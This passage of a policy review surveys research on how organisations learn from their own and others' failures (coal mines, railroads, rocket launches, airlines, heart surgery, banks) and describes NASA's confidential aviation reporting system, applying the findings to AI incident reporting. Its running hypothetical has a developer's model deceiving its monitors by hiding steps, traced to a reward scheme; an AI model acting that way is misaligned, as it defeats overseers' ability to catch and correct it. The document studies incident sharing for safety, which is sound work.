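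Baum and Dahlin's explanation is that a company close to its target refines what it already does, while one far from its target looks for ideas elsewhere. In a later review, Dahlin and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, saying that railroads with higher accident costs than their peers learned faster, and mainly from those peers.

This is better evidence of when companies learn from each other than of how much they learn. It suggests that B would look hardest at other developers' incidents if it knew that its own record was unusual. B can't know that without some idea of what is normal, which government-only reporting hides. Even California's yearly totals might help, because B could see whether it was finding deception more or less often than the rest of the industry.

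### Fatal accidents in coal mines

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, asked whether fatal accidents in US coal mines made later ones less likely, both at the same mine and elsewhere. He used federal Mine Safety and Health Administration data on 938 fatal incidents at 20,864 mines between 1983 and 2006. He found that mines learned both from their own accidents (direct learning) and from accidents at other mines (vicarious learning). The table gives the effect sizes published by BYU, where he taught.

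| Event | Where the risk of a fatal accident fell | Size of the fall | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident | The same mine (direct) | About 85% | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth |
| Minor accident | The same mine (direct) | 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident | Any mine in the US (mostly vicarious) | 2.5–3% | Stronger in the third and fourth years, then tapering off |

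The 85% figure measures what a mine learned from deaths among its own workers, so it has no bearing on what B would learn from A.

The 85% fall is also a fall in a very small risk. Madsen put the average mine's rate at one fatal accident every 250 years, or a chance of about 0.8% in any two years. An 85% fall would reduce that to 0.12%. At the average rate, the mines that had the 938 accidents would together have had about 7.5 more in the following two years, and an 85% fall would reduce that to about one. Mines with fatal accidents are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the real numbers are probably higher, but the 85% estimate still seems to depend on a difference of fairly few accidents.

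Some of the fall in accidents may be due to fewer people being at risk rather than to learning. A mine that closes its damaged sections after an explosion has fewer people underground, and unless the regression accounts for this properly, the mine will look more careful than it is.

The vicarious effect is much smaller than the direct one at each mine, but it applies to thousands of mines. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% fall across the country would prevent about one a year. The 85% fall at one average mine would prevent about 0.007 accidents over two years. On these figures, nearly all the benefit of learning from an accident goes to other mines, though some of those belong to the same company.

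The balance would be different in an industry with few organisations. If ten AI developers responded in the same proportions as the mines, the nine that only heard about an incident would together gain between a quarter and a third of what the tenth gained from having it. This estimate is probably too low for developers A and B, which share a training method and so have much more in common than two random coal mines.

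The 2.5–3% estimate is also somewhat doubtful. About 156 fatal accidents happened in any four-year period. If each one cut the risk elsewhere by 2.5% for four years, and the cuts compounded, the risk would fall by an implausibly large 98%. Either people learn much less from each further accident than from the one before, or the estimate includes some of the long decline in mining deaths that had other causes. American coal miners now die at about 4% of the 1900 rate.

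### Disasters in the same state

*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) deals better with long-term trends. It studied five disasters, defined as accidents with at least five deaths, that struck American underground coal mines between 2000 and 2014. It followed the other mines in the same state for two years before and two years after each disaster. The regression had a separate control for every mine and every quarter, so a steady national improvement could not produce the result. The study left out the five mines where the disasters happened, partly because physical damage could affect what those mines did next, so the effect it measured is that of a disaster at another mine.

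In the second year after a disaster, less-severe accidents (those that caused no death or permanent disability) at the other mines in the state fell by 18% of their average rate. Deaths fell by 80%, but they were also unusually low in three of the eight quarters before the disasters, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues warn against taking the 80% at face value. Less-severe accidents were not unusually low beforehand. Mines also produced 11% less coal per hour of work, and the number of coal-mining managers in the state rose by more than 40%, so the mines seem to have changed how they worked.

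They also estimated the direct effect of a death at a mine on later accidents there. Less-severe accidents fell by 14% in the second year, but deaths and other severe accidents did not change significantly. These results are far from Madsen's 85%. Deaths are so rare that a moderate effect could easily go undetected, though one as large as 85% would be harder to miss. The two studies also cover different periods, and Madsen's sample was not limited to underground mines.

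Together, the results suggest that mines responded at least as strongly to a nearby disaster as to a death on their own site. The comparison is unfair because a disaster kills more people and gets far more attention than a single death.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues explain the change with a model in which a disaster makes any future accident more expensive, because the public is outraged and a court or regulator is more likely to call the next accident negligent. Mines respond by spending more on safety. The researchers do not think the mines had mainly discovered something new about explosions. The government did not inspect the other mines in the state more often, so pressure from inspectors cannot explain the change.

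Mines responded more strongly to nearby disasters, which suggests that they were not mostly learning about causes, since an engineer 1,000 kilometres away can read about the cause of an explosion as easily as one next door. Mines within 200 kilometres of a disaster responded much as mines in the same state did, but the effect was weaker when the researchers widened the radius to 400 kilometres. Web searches for "mining accident" were also concentrated near the disasters. This evidence is not conclusive, because the controls for each quarter remove any response that all American mines shared, so a lesson that reached every mine in the country would not show up in the results.

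If public pressure causes most of the improvement, a de-identified account would be worth less to B than its content suggests, because B's engineers could read a complete causal account in private and its managers might still feel no urgency. Madsen could not establish why mines improved either. He guessed that deaths elsewhere served as a "wake-up call" to follow procedures that mines already had. Pressure can also produce an expensive response. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that the lost output was worth about 2.5 times as much as the avoided injuries and deaths.

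### Rocket launches and near misses

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches by companies and government programmes, from Sputnik 1 in October 1957 to March 2004. According to the blog post *celebrate failure part 1* (2012), the launches came from 36 organisations in nine countries, and 443 of them failed. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, gives the number of failures as 426. By either count, a little under one launch in ten failed.

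Madsen and Desai studied whether each launch failed, so they used logistic regression, a version of the method for yes-or-no outcomes. They entered an organisation's past successes and past failures as separate variables. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again, while past successes brought little significant improvement.

They also estimated that, after one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at these rates, 56% of the lesson from a failure would remain after five years, while only 12% of the lesson from a success would remain after two.

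These are direct effects, like the 85% for mines. They show that organisations learned more from their own failures than from their successes, but they don't measure how much a launch company learned from a competitor's failures.

Selection could account for part of the result. A programme whose rockets keep failing may lose its funding and stop launching. Programmes that failed early and are still launching years later would then disproportionately be those that fixed the problem. This is Denrell's undersampling of failure again, and it would make programmes appear to learn more from failure than they do.

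Madsen and Desai's favourite example was a near miss in 2002, when a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch and struck one of the solid rocket boosters. The mission went ahead, and NASA did little to follow up (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). The following year, foam shed in the same way destroyed *Columbia* and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned much of the same information from the *Atlantis* incident, but it had treated the mission as a success.

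A could easily make the same mistake. Its model finished training and nobody was hurt, so a busy team could retrain it and move on. Minor accidents had only a weak effect in the mines Madsen studied (7%, gone after a year), which also suggests that organisations learn little from events that do little harm.

Organisations can learn a lot from near misses in the right conditions, though. Dahlin and colleagues describe a study by Kim and Miner (2007) in which banks learned more from other banks that nearly failed than from banks that did fail. A bank that recovers can explain what went wrong and how it got out of trouble, whereas a failed bank disappears. If the same is true of AI, an account of one developer's incident would be more useful to other developers if it included how the problem was fixed. Dahlin and colleagues add that others can learn from a near miss only if somebody records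 it or it is easy to observe. Banks' ratings made their difficulties visible to everyone in the industry, but there is no such public sign when a model deceives its monitors inside one company.

### How lessons fade

The lessons from a mine's own fatal accidents were lost after about five years, which was faster than Madsen expected. He pointed to staff turnover, which was 37% a year in mining. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only 40% of the people at a mine during an accident would still be there after two years, and 10% after five.

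That fits the fifth year well but the second year less well, since the full effect lasted two years even though more than half the witnesses left in that time. The vicarious effect instead grew in the third and fourth years. BYU's account attributes this growth to tighter regulation, which does not depend on anyone remembering the accident that prompted it.

Launch organisations retained their lessons for longer. According to strategy+business, the wish to fix errors, document why failures happened and hold somebody responsible helped them to put the lessons in a lasting form. AI developers might benefit in the same way. The engineer who traced the deception by A's model to its reward scheme may leave within a couple of years, but a written account of the cause can remain available at A and at any other company that has a copy.

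Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argued that forgetting is part of a cycle. They first studied NASA's *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, 17 years apart, and developed a theory from them. In their theory, a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from goals such as efficiency and innovation. As the memory of the error fades, the organisation returns to those goals, which eventually leads to another error.

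They then tested the theory on all the companies that introduced newly approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error, such as the withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons or a new boxed warning on its label. Afterwards, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This extra caution declined over time.

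Patents may have fallen simply because a company that has just lost a profitable drug has less money for new research. The rise in testing is harder to explain that way, because testing costs money too. Polidoro said that no observation in the sample showed a company doing equally well at safety and at its other goals. The researchers blamed forgetting on staff turnover, reorganisations, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error.

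This study also concerns direct learning, but if attention to safety fades when nothing goes wrong, as its account of forgetting suggests, news of other companies' failures could help B stay attentive. In coal mining, such news arrived about 39 times a year. Frontier developers have a strong incentive to put speed ahead of caution, and under government-only reporting B would have only its own incidents as reminders.

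### Learning in data that contain none

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, argued that some of the evidence for direct learning may be a product of the research method. Archival studies like those above repeatedly found that organisations learned a great deal from failure, but researchers who spent time inside organisations, particularly hospitals, found such learning to be rare.

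To test the method, Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 imaginary attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. They then ran the standard regression, which includes running totals of both past successes and past failures. In their published example, six attempts failed, and each failure appeared to lower the chance of another by about three percentage points, a statistically significant effect. They repeated the test on 1,000 new sets of random data and got significant results about half the time, when this should happen only 5% of the time.

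A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company launches eight rockets and every fourth one fails.

| Launch | Past successes | Past failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Failure |

The company has not improved, since one launch in four fails in the first half of the table and one in four in the second. But the standard regression gives this result:

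**chance of failure = −0.2 + 0.3 × past successes − 0.9 × past failures**

Taken literally, a failure makes the next one 90 percentage points less likely, and every success makes failure more likely.

The problem arises because the launches fall into groups with the same number of past failures, and a failure can only come last in its group. The first four launches all have zero past failures, and the fourth failed, which raised the count to one. The failure therefore came when the number of past successes was at its highest for the group, so the regression estimates that past successes make failure more likely. The same thing happens in the next group. But launch 5 succeeded with three past successes, the same number as launch 4. The only number that changed between the two launches is the count of past failures, so the regression estimates that past failures make failure less likely.

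Bennett and Snyder call this the *induced slope* effect. It occurs whether or not the failures are evenly spaced, because in every group except possibly the last, a run of successes ends with one failure.

They also identified a problem with the test for statistical significance. An unlucky failure in the first year stays in a running total for good, so the totals drift in a *random walk*, in which each step starts from where the last one ended. The usual test assumes that the influence of old events fades. When it doesn't, large results occur by chance much more often than the test allows for. Economists call this the *unit root* problem.

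Bennett and Snyder recommend counting only failures from the last few attempts. On random data with no learning, this method gave an average effect of zero, as it should. When they added a small amount of learning (a one-point fall in the chance of failure for each failure in the last five attempts), the method detected it and estimated its size correctly on average.

They then applied both methods to liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011, treating an operation as a failure if the patient died within a day. The standard regression, on 41,704 operations at 99 centres, appeared to show strong learning from failure. But when they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the same regression showed about twice as much learning.

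The better method, applied to about 111,600 operations, showed no sign of learning. After a death, the next patient at the same centre was 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points *more* likely to die within a day, against an average risk of about 1.1%. A centre that had worse results for a while, perhaps because it was short of experienced staff, would produce this pattern. Earlier deaths among the previous ten operations made no clear difference.

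This is good evidence that transplant centres did not learn quickly, but weaker evidence that they did not learn at all. Operations at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so ten operations cover roughly three months. A centre that took a year to change its procedures after a death would show no effect in that time. In Gowrisankaran and colleagues' study, less severe accidents did not fall significantly until the third quarter after a disaster.

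### Which findings the objection reaches

Madsen and Desai's launch study is the most exposed to this objection, because its outcome is the success or failure of one launch and its main variables are an organisation's accumulated successes and failures, as in the table of eight rockets. They reported that failures help and successes don't, which is also the pattern we would expect if the objection is right. Discounting old launches should reduce the unit root problem, because their influence then fades, but it does not obviously remove the induced slope. The claim that launch organisations learned more from failure than from success therefore needs support from a different method.

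Bennett and Snyder also list Baum and Dahlin's railroad study as an example, but the induced slope should matter less in that study. A large railroad has many accidents a year, and the outcome was accident cost per mile, so a single accident does not end a run of successes. The railroads' experience variables still accumulate over time, so the significance tests could be unreliable.

Madsen's mine study is not on the list. The effect in that study was also strong for two years and gone by the fifth, which a permanent running total would not naturally produce. The study's weaknesses are the ones described above, such as the small number of repeat accidents.

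Bennett and Snyder did not claim to have refuted any of these studies. They noted that each one departs from the standard regression in some way, and that additional controls might weaken or remove the problem. The bias evidently does not determine every result. One of their own examples, Staats and Gino's (2013) study of heart surgeons, used past successes and failures and found that a surgeon's own failures made later failures more likely, the opposite of what the induced slope would produce.

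The objection threatens vicarious effects less, though Bennett and Snyder did not test them. The induced slope arises because an organisation's own failure ends its run of successes, which a competitor's failure does not do. If failures elsewhere come at random, the induced slope should not push γ in either direction. In the study of heart surgeons, Dahlin and colleagues report that other surgeons' failures significantly improved a surgeon's later success rate. They suggest that surgeons blamed their own failures on bad luck but their colleagues' failures on mistakes, and so thought they could learn more from their colleagues' failures.

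The greater problem for γ is that the total number of failures in an industry's history can only go up, while rockets, trains and mines have become safer for many reasons, so the two will appear related even if nobody learns from anyone. Gowrisankaran and colleagues' study avoids this problem and uses a fixed period around each disaster rather than a running total. The 18% fall it found in less-severe accidents is therefore the most trustworthy estimate here of a response to somebody else's failure, although it rests on five disasters and may reflect public pressure more than new knowledge.

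### Accidents that everyone could see

All these studies concern failures that were hard to hide. University of Colorado Denver describes failures in space launches as "high profile and hard to conceal", and Madsen notes that investigations "invariably follow" disasters in mining, industry and transport. Other mines and railroads could usually find out that an accident had happened, and often why. They also had help from investigators and regulators. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours* counts their recommendations and rules among the ways that railroads learn from accidents.

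None of these studies makes the comparison that would be useful for B, between accidents that other companies heard about and similar accidents that they did not. A negative γ shows that organisations improved after failures they could observe, but not how much of that improvement they would have lost if the same reports had gone only to a government office. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, through leaks or new rules based on the secret reports.

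Differences in publicity provide the closest thing to a test. Dahlin and colleagues cite work by Desai (2011), who found that when the press paid more attention to an accident, organisations invested more in preventing the next one, for example by laying new railway track. However, they point out that publicity both makes information about causes and remedies easier to find and puts reputations at risk. A de-identified account would preserve some of the information and remove most of the risk to A's reputation, but these studies don't show how much B would learn from the information alone.

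## How a lesson passes from one organisation to another

When a freight train derails, another railroad can become safer even if nobody there reads about the derailment. The railroad might copy a change it sees a competitor make, follow an investigator's recommendation or obey a new rule. If AI developers learn mainly from recommendations and rules, one developer may not need to see another's incident report, as long as somebody competent reads it.

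### Four routes between railroads

Dahlin and Baum distinguished four ways American freight railroads learned from accidents between 1975 and 2001. The right-hand column below applies each to A's incident.

| Route | On the railways | The equivalent for A's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis | A railroad studies its own accident | A traces the deception to its reward scheme |
| Imitation | Other railroads copy its response | B notices that A has dropped the scheme, and drops it too |
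| Recommendations | An outside body investigates one accident and recommends changes | An agency investigates and advises developers to test for hidden steps |
| Regulation | An outside body looks for patterns across many accidents, and a regulator acts on them | An agency finds the same cause at several developers and makes the test compulsory |

Railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, but they did so through outside bodies. An accident at one railroad led to recommendations and regulation, which led to improvement at another.

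A regression can show this. Suppose that each accident elsewhere goes with 0.1 fewer accidents at a given railroad. Researchers then add the recommendations and rules that followed those accidents as separate variables. If the effect of the accidents themselves shrinks to 0.02, about four fifths of the improvement went through the recommendations and rules, and little of it came from railroads watching one another. (These figures are invented.)

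Dahlin and Baum also found that railroads learned more from outside bodies' recommendations than from those bodies' analyses. This counts slightly against the idea that B needs a causal account. A railroad that learns a worn bearing caused a derailment still has to work out what to do about it, but it can act directly on a recommendation to inspect bearings more often. However, whoever writes the recommendation must understand the cause, and under government-only reporting the agency would have to write it.

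Imitation can fail even between organisations that use the same equipment. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) gives the example of Concorde, which British Airways and Air France both flew. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made changes to the aircraft's water deflector that British Airways had recommended in 1995.

Dahlin and Baum concluded that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". Their data cover the same industry and years as Baum and Dahlin's earlier railroad study, so the two studies are not independent. Bennett and Snyder's doubts about running totals of accidents may apply to both.

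### When an outside body does the learning

Airlines show a similar pattern. Madsen and Desai (2018), in *No Firm Is an Island*, studied large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011. How quickly the airlines learned from failures depended on how strongly regulators and other organisations with industry-wide influence monitored the industry, and on how active those organisations were. They judged such industry-wide forces to be a major driver of improvement.

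This affects how to read γ, the coefficient for vicarious learning in the accident studies. Suppose a plane crashes because of a faulty cargo door and the regulator orders every airline to replace the door. Accidents then fall even at airlines whose engineers know nothing about the crash. In a regression that leaves out the order, this drop would look like airlines learning from one another.

The two studies cover different industries and come from different researchers, which makes their agreement more convincing. But neither is an experiment. For example, countries with active aviation regulators may also have richer airlines with newer planes, which could explain some of the regulators' apparent effect.

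If the finding is right, government-only reporting could work for B, provided that the agency investigates incidents and acts on what it finds. But the agencies that receive AI reports are not all equipped to investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends its own investigators to examine wreckage and interview crews. By contrast, California's office starts from a developer's short statement, and even the root-cause analysis that the EU receives is the developer's own work.

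The NTSB cannot order railroads to act on its findings, so it often depends on the Federal Railroad Administration to turn its recommendations into rules. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), journalists at the University of Maryland's Howard Center, found that the regulator fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations that investigators made to it from 2015 to 2024. The regulator says there has been action on more than 70%. It plans no immediate action on the rest, generally because officials consider them infeasible or think existing regulations can deal with the problem. The journalists also followed reforms that investigators had recommended repeatedly, sometimes for decades, and described a cycle in which the industry objected, the regulator did nothing, Congress gave in and another accident followed.

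These figures show how many of the lessons in an agency's files can fail to reach the companies it oversees. In the invented example used earlier, an agency received 12 incident reports a year. If each report led to one recommendation and the regulator fully implemented five in every 81, it would fully implement fewer than one a year. The figures do not contradict Dahlin and Baum, who studied an earlier period. Investigators can also address recommendations directly to railroads, which may adopt them without waiting for a rule.

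Rules can also harm the companies that follow them. DeVaughn and Leary studied the strict temporary regulations meant to protect new American banks from failing in their first years. They argue that these rules hinder banks from developing successful routines and limit their capacity to learn, which leaves them vulnerable. Similarly, if B had to run a test for hidden steps and its engineers did not know why the test existed, they might pass it and miss a slightly different form of deception. An agency that explained the failure behind its rule would reduce this risk, even if it never mentioned A.

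### Accidents with several causes

Haunschild and Sullivan asked whether airlines learn more from accidents with varied causes or from accidents with simple ones. They used the NTSB's records of 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Two coders read each report and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured the variety of causes with this formula:

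**variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with a single cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10, because its causes are spread more evenly across categories.

The airlines averaged about 4.1 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. When the causes within an airline's recent accidents were one standard deviation more varied (a typical difference between airlines), its later rate was 0.88 lower, or about 22% of the average. Variety across all of an airline's accidents in the previous three years had a larger effect. An airline with one standard deviation more of this variety had a later rate 1.66 lower, or about 41% of the average.

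Haunschild and Sullivan's explanation is that a company is tempted to blame the pilot for a simple accident, but looks deeper into the causes of a complicated one. An airline executive gave them an example of two accidents at the airline within a year. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace the drive covers on a plane's engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked into them together and saw that people had been hurrying in both. The company's culture put great weight on departing on time.

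Having more errors of one type did not generally lead an airline to have fewer errors of that type later, except in accidents with only one cause.

The result for variety across accidents is large but less reliable than the result for variety within accidents. An airline with one accident in three years has little chance to show variety across accidents, so this measure correlated closely with the number of recent accidents (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The regression controlled for the number of accidents, but the effects of two such closely correlated measures are hard to separate. An airline that has just had many different accidents may also have been unlucky, in which case its record would probably improve anyway. Variety within accidents depended less on the number of accidents.

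All of this concerns what airlines learned from their own accidents. The largest carriers did not benefit from variety in their accidents, but they did improve as the industry flew more miles. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that large airlines have better access to information about the rest of the industry and are more likely to have departments that analyse it. But they also note that regulators may put more pressure on large airlines, and miles flown would also reflect improvements in technology. This is therefore only weak evidence that large companies learn from others' failures.

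The study still suggests a reason to pool incidents from several developers. Suppose four developers each have one incident, with four different causes. Each developer's record scores 0 for variety, while the four incidents together score 1.39. If all four happened because teams were rushing to release a model, no single developer would be likely to notice this pattern. Under government-only reporting, the agency could notice it, but only if it collected accounts of the causes.

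### Learning from a colleague's failure

The best-known evidence that people learn more from others' failures than from their own comes from the study of heart surgeons mentioned in the last section. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts across 6,516 operations, from October 1999 to September 2009, as they learned to perform bypass surgery on a beating heart. The procedure was then new, and surgeons had previously stopped the heart to operate. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3% of cases.

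They estimated how a patient's risk of death changed with the surgeon's own record and the records of other surgeons at the same hospital. Their regression adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and changes from month to month.

| Earlier experience | Change in the odds of death for each further case | Change in performance for one standard deviation more |
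|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower | 46% better |
| Surgeon's own failure | 19% higher | 76% worse |
| Colleague's failure | 3.5% lower | 37.5% better |
| Colleague's success | No significant change | No significant change |

A surgeon's own failures did less damage when colleagues had also failed many times. KC and colleagues suggest that seeing others fail makes people more willing to accept responsibility for their own mistakes. But they did not directly measure what the surgeons thought, so this remains a theory.

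The table also omits the result that matters most to B. Failures at *other* hospitals had no significant effect on a surgeon's performance, even though the surgeons there were learning the same operation in the same state. KC and colleagues included this test to check that general improvements in technology had not produced their main result. But it also suggests that lessons passed between surgeons at the same hospital and seldom reached other hospitals. Colleagues can ask each other what went wrong, whereas surgeons elsewhere may never hear about a death. As in the study of coal-mining disasters, the test would not detect a lesson that reached everyone at once. KC and colleagues also could not tell what any surgeon knew about another's cases.

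The effect of colleagues' failures is less certain than its size suggests. It was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that an effect at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if colleagues' failures made no difference. Researchers usually require one in twenty. Gino has also faced allegations of falsified data in other papers, which Gino denies. In response, a project called Many Co-Authors asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from. The allegations are another reason to repeat the surgery study, though they do not show that anything is wrong with its data.

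A later study, *Giving up learning from failures* (Lee and Park, 2024), reached a different conclusion about surgeons' own failures. It used data on 307 heart surgeons at 133 California hospitals from 2003 to 2018, and found that surgeons learned from their failures at first but stopped after a certain number. Park (2023), in *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare*, attributes this to falling motivation, since each further failure still offers something to learn. Surgeons who seemed more able to learn kept learning for longer, according to Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*.

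Experiments support part of the Massachusetts result. In *Not Learning From Failure*, participants answered two-choice questions and then heard whether they were right. Either response revealed the correct answer, but people who heard that they were wrong learned less, even when the researchers offered rewards for learning. When participants saw other people's results instead, they learned as much from failures as from successes. The researchers argue that failing hurts people's pride, so they stop paying attention. These findings support the idea that people learn more easily from others' failures than from their own, but not the further idea that others' failures teach more than others' successes.

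B's engineers might therefore take A's incident more seriously than A's engineers do, since they have no reason to be embarrassed by it. But they would need enough background to use what they read. Desai (2016), in *Learning to learn from failures*, found that railroads' ability to learn from failures depended on knowledge gained from operating trains. Frontier developers should mostly have the equivalent background because they have trained many models, although a new company might need more explanation.

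### Failures that somebody recovered from

A failure usually shows what not to do, which can leave many options open. *You Think Failure is Hard*, a review of psychological research, concludes that the information in failure is less direct than in success and harder to extract. If there are only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong is as good as learning that the other is right. But if B is choosing among ten reward schemes and hears that one failed, nine remain, and some of those may have the same flaw. If B also hears which scheme solved the problem, it can try that one.

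This could help explain Kim and Miner's finding, described in the last section, that American banks gained more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures.

Survival was the test of whether a bank had learned, so other explanations are possible. When the local economy improves, troubled banks are more likely to recover and their neighbours are more likely to survive. High survival after a group of near-failures might therefore partly reflect a better economy rather than learning.

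*Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) looked at both success and recovery. According to KC and colleagues, success and near-failure together helped firms survive by more than the sum of their separate effects. One plausible reason is that a firm can compare what it did in each case. B could make a similar comparison if A's account covered two training runs that differed only in the reward scheme, with the model hiding its steps in one run but not the other. Miner worked on both bank studies, so they are better seen as one line of research than as two independent confirmations.

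### Near misses mistaken for success

Organisations can easily overlook a near miss in which nothing visibly went wrong, as NASA did when foam struck *Atlantis*. KC and colleagues cite Dillon and Tinsley (2008) for the finding that organisations often fail to learn from near misses. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people judged a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck much as they judged one whose project had simply gone well. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices, apparently because the good outcomes made the danger seem smaller.

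Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same tendency in American airlines, using data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

These results suggest that the wording of a report matters a great deal. A could truthfully describe the same incident in two ways. If A writes that it "identified and resolved the behaviour before release", B would probably read this as a success for A's safeguards. If A instead writes that its monitors missed the hidden steps for nine days, and that an engineer found them while looking into an unrelated fault, B would see that the safeguards had failed and that A had been lucky.

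The agency's staff could make the same mistake as B. If people tend to treat near misses as evidence of safety, they will also tend to decide that near misses do not meet California's catastrophic-risk condition.

### The details another developer needs

The evidence that outside bodies matter is fairly good, because it comes from both railroads and airlines. Much less research has tested what makes one account more useful than another, and none of the studies above compared companies given a detailed report with companies given a vague one. The table therefore combines the studies' findings with some inference about what B would do with each detail.

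| Detail in the report | What B could do with it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The training method and the kind of task involved | Check whether it has the same problem | Mostly inference; no study above tested it |
| All the contributing causes, and how they combined | Look for a deeper problem, such as pressure to release quickly | One study, by Haunschild and Sullivan, of airlines' own accidents |
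| How A discovered the behaviour, and how it appeared in the logs | Search its own logs for the same signs | Mostly inference; no study above tested it |
| What A changed, and whether that worked | Copy the remedy | Related studies of banks; railroads' greater use of recommendations than of analyses |
| What could have happened, and what prevented it | Recognise a lucky escape | Experiments and one study of airlines, by overlapping groups of researchers |

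An agency that wanted to compare incidents would also need developers to describe causes consistently. Haunschild and Sullivan could measure variety only because they had detailed reports and a single set of categories for sorting them. Two coders classified the causes independently, and their agreement scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Categories alone would not be enough for B, however, because "reward design" might be an accurate label for A's incident but would also cover many reward schemes that work well.

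A's name does not appear in the table. B might want it to ask questions, but an agency that knew who had reported the incident could pass the questions on. The training method is harder to deal with because it could identify A if only one or two developers are known to use it.

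## Confidential reporting systems in aviation, rail and nuclear power

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

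TWA's pilots were in the same position as developer B. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to pay for an *intermediary*, a body that receives reports, analyses them and passes on the lessons. It gave the job to the space agency NASA because the FAA's own "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the system, as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

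### One report's path through the ASRS

Suppose an airline pilot taxiing at Los Angeles in the rain turns towards a closed strip of pavement because the painted X that marks it is hard to see. The pilot stops in time and later files a report with NASA. Anyone in aviation can file, but most reports come from pilots. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from other civilian pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, 266 from air traffic controllers and 260 from mechanics.

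A pilot who may have broken a rule has a personal reason to file a report. The FAA can still find that a violation took place, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold: the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the pilot had no violation on record in the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within 10 days. With certain exceptions, the FAA also cannot use the report itself in enforcement (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

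Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell what matters. If the first officer has also filed, they combine the two reports into one record. They still know who the pilot is, so they can telephone to ask, for example, whether the runway lights made the X harder to see.

NASA then removes the pilot's name and other identifying details. It sends back the top strip of the form, which the pilot can later show the FAA as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. After that, NASA can't leak the pilot's name or give it to a court, but it also can't ask the pilot any more questions.

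The lesson can leave NASA in several forms:

- An *alert* goes to whoever has the power to fix the problem. In 2023, NASA sent one about markings at Los Angeles, and the airport replied that it would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct a mismatch between a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart.
- A searchable public database holds the de-identified accounts that analysts have selected for full analysis. People have searched it more than 420,000 times since 2006.
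- A monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, prints excerpts and gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.
- NASA also discusses hazards with the FAA in monthly calls and publishes longer studies.

The ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received. NASA has no authority to make anyone act on an alert.

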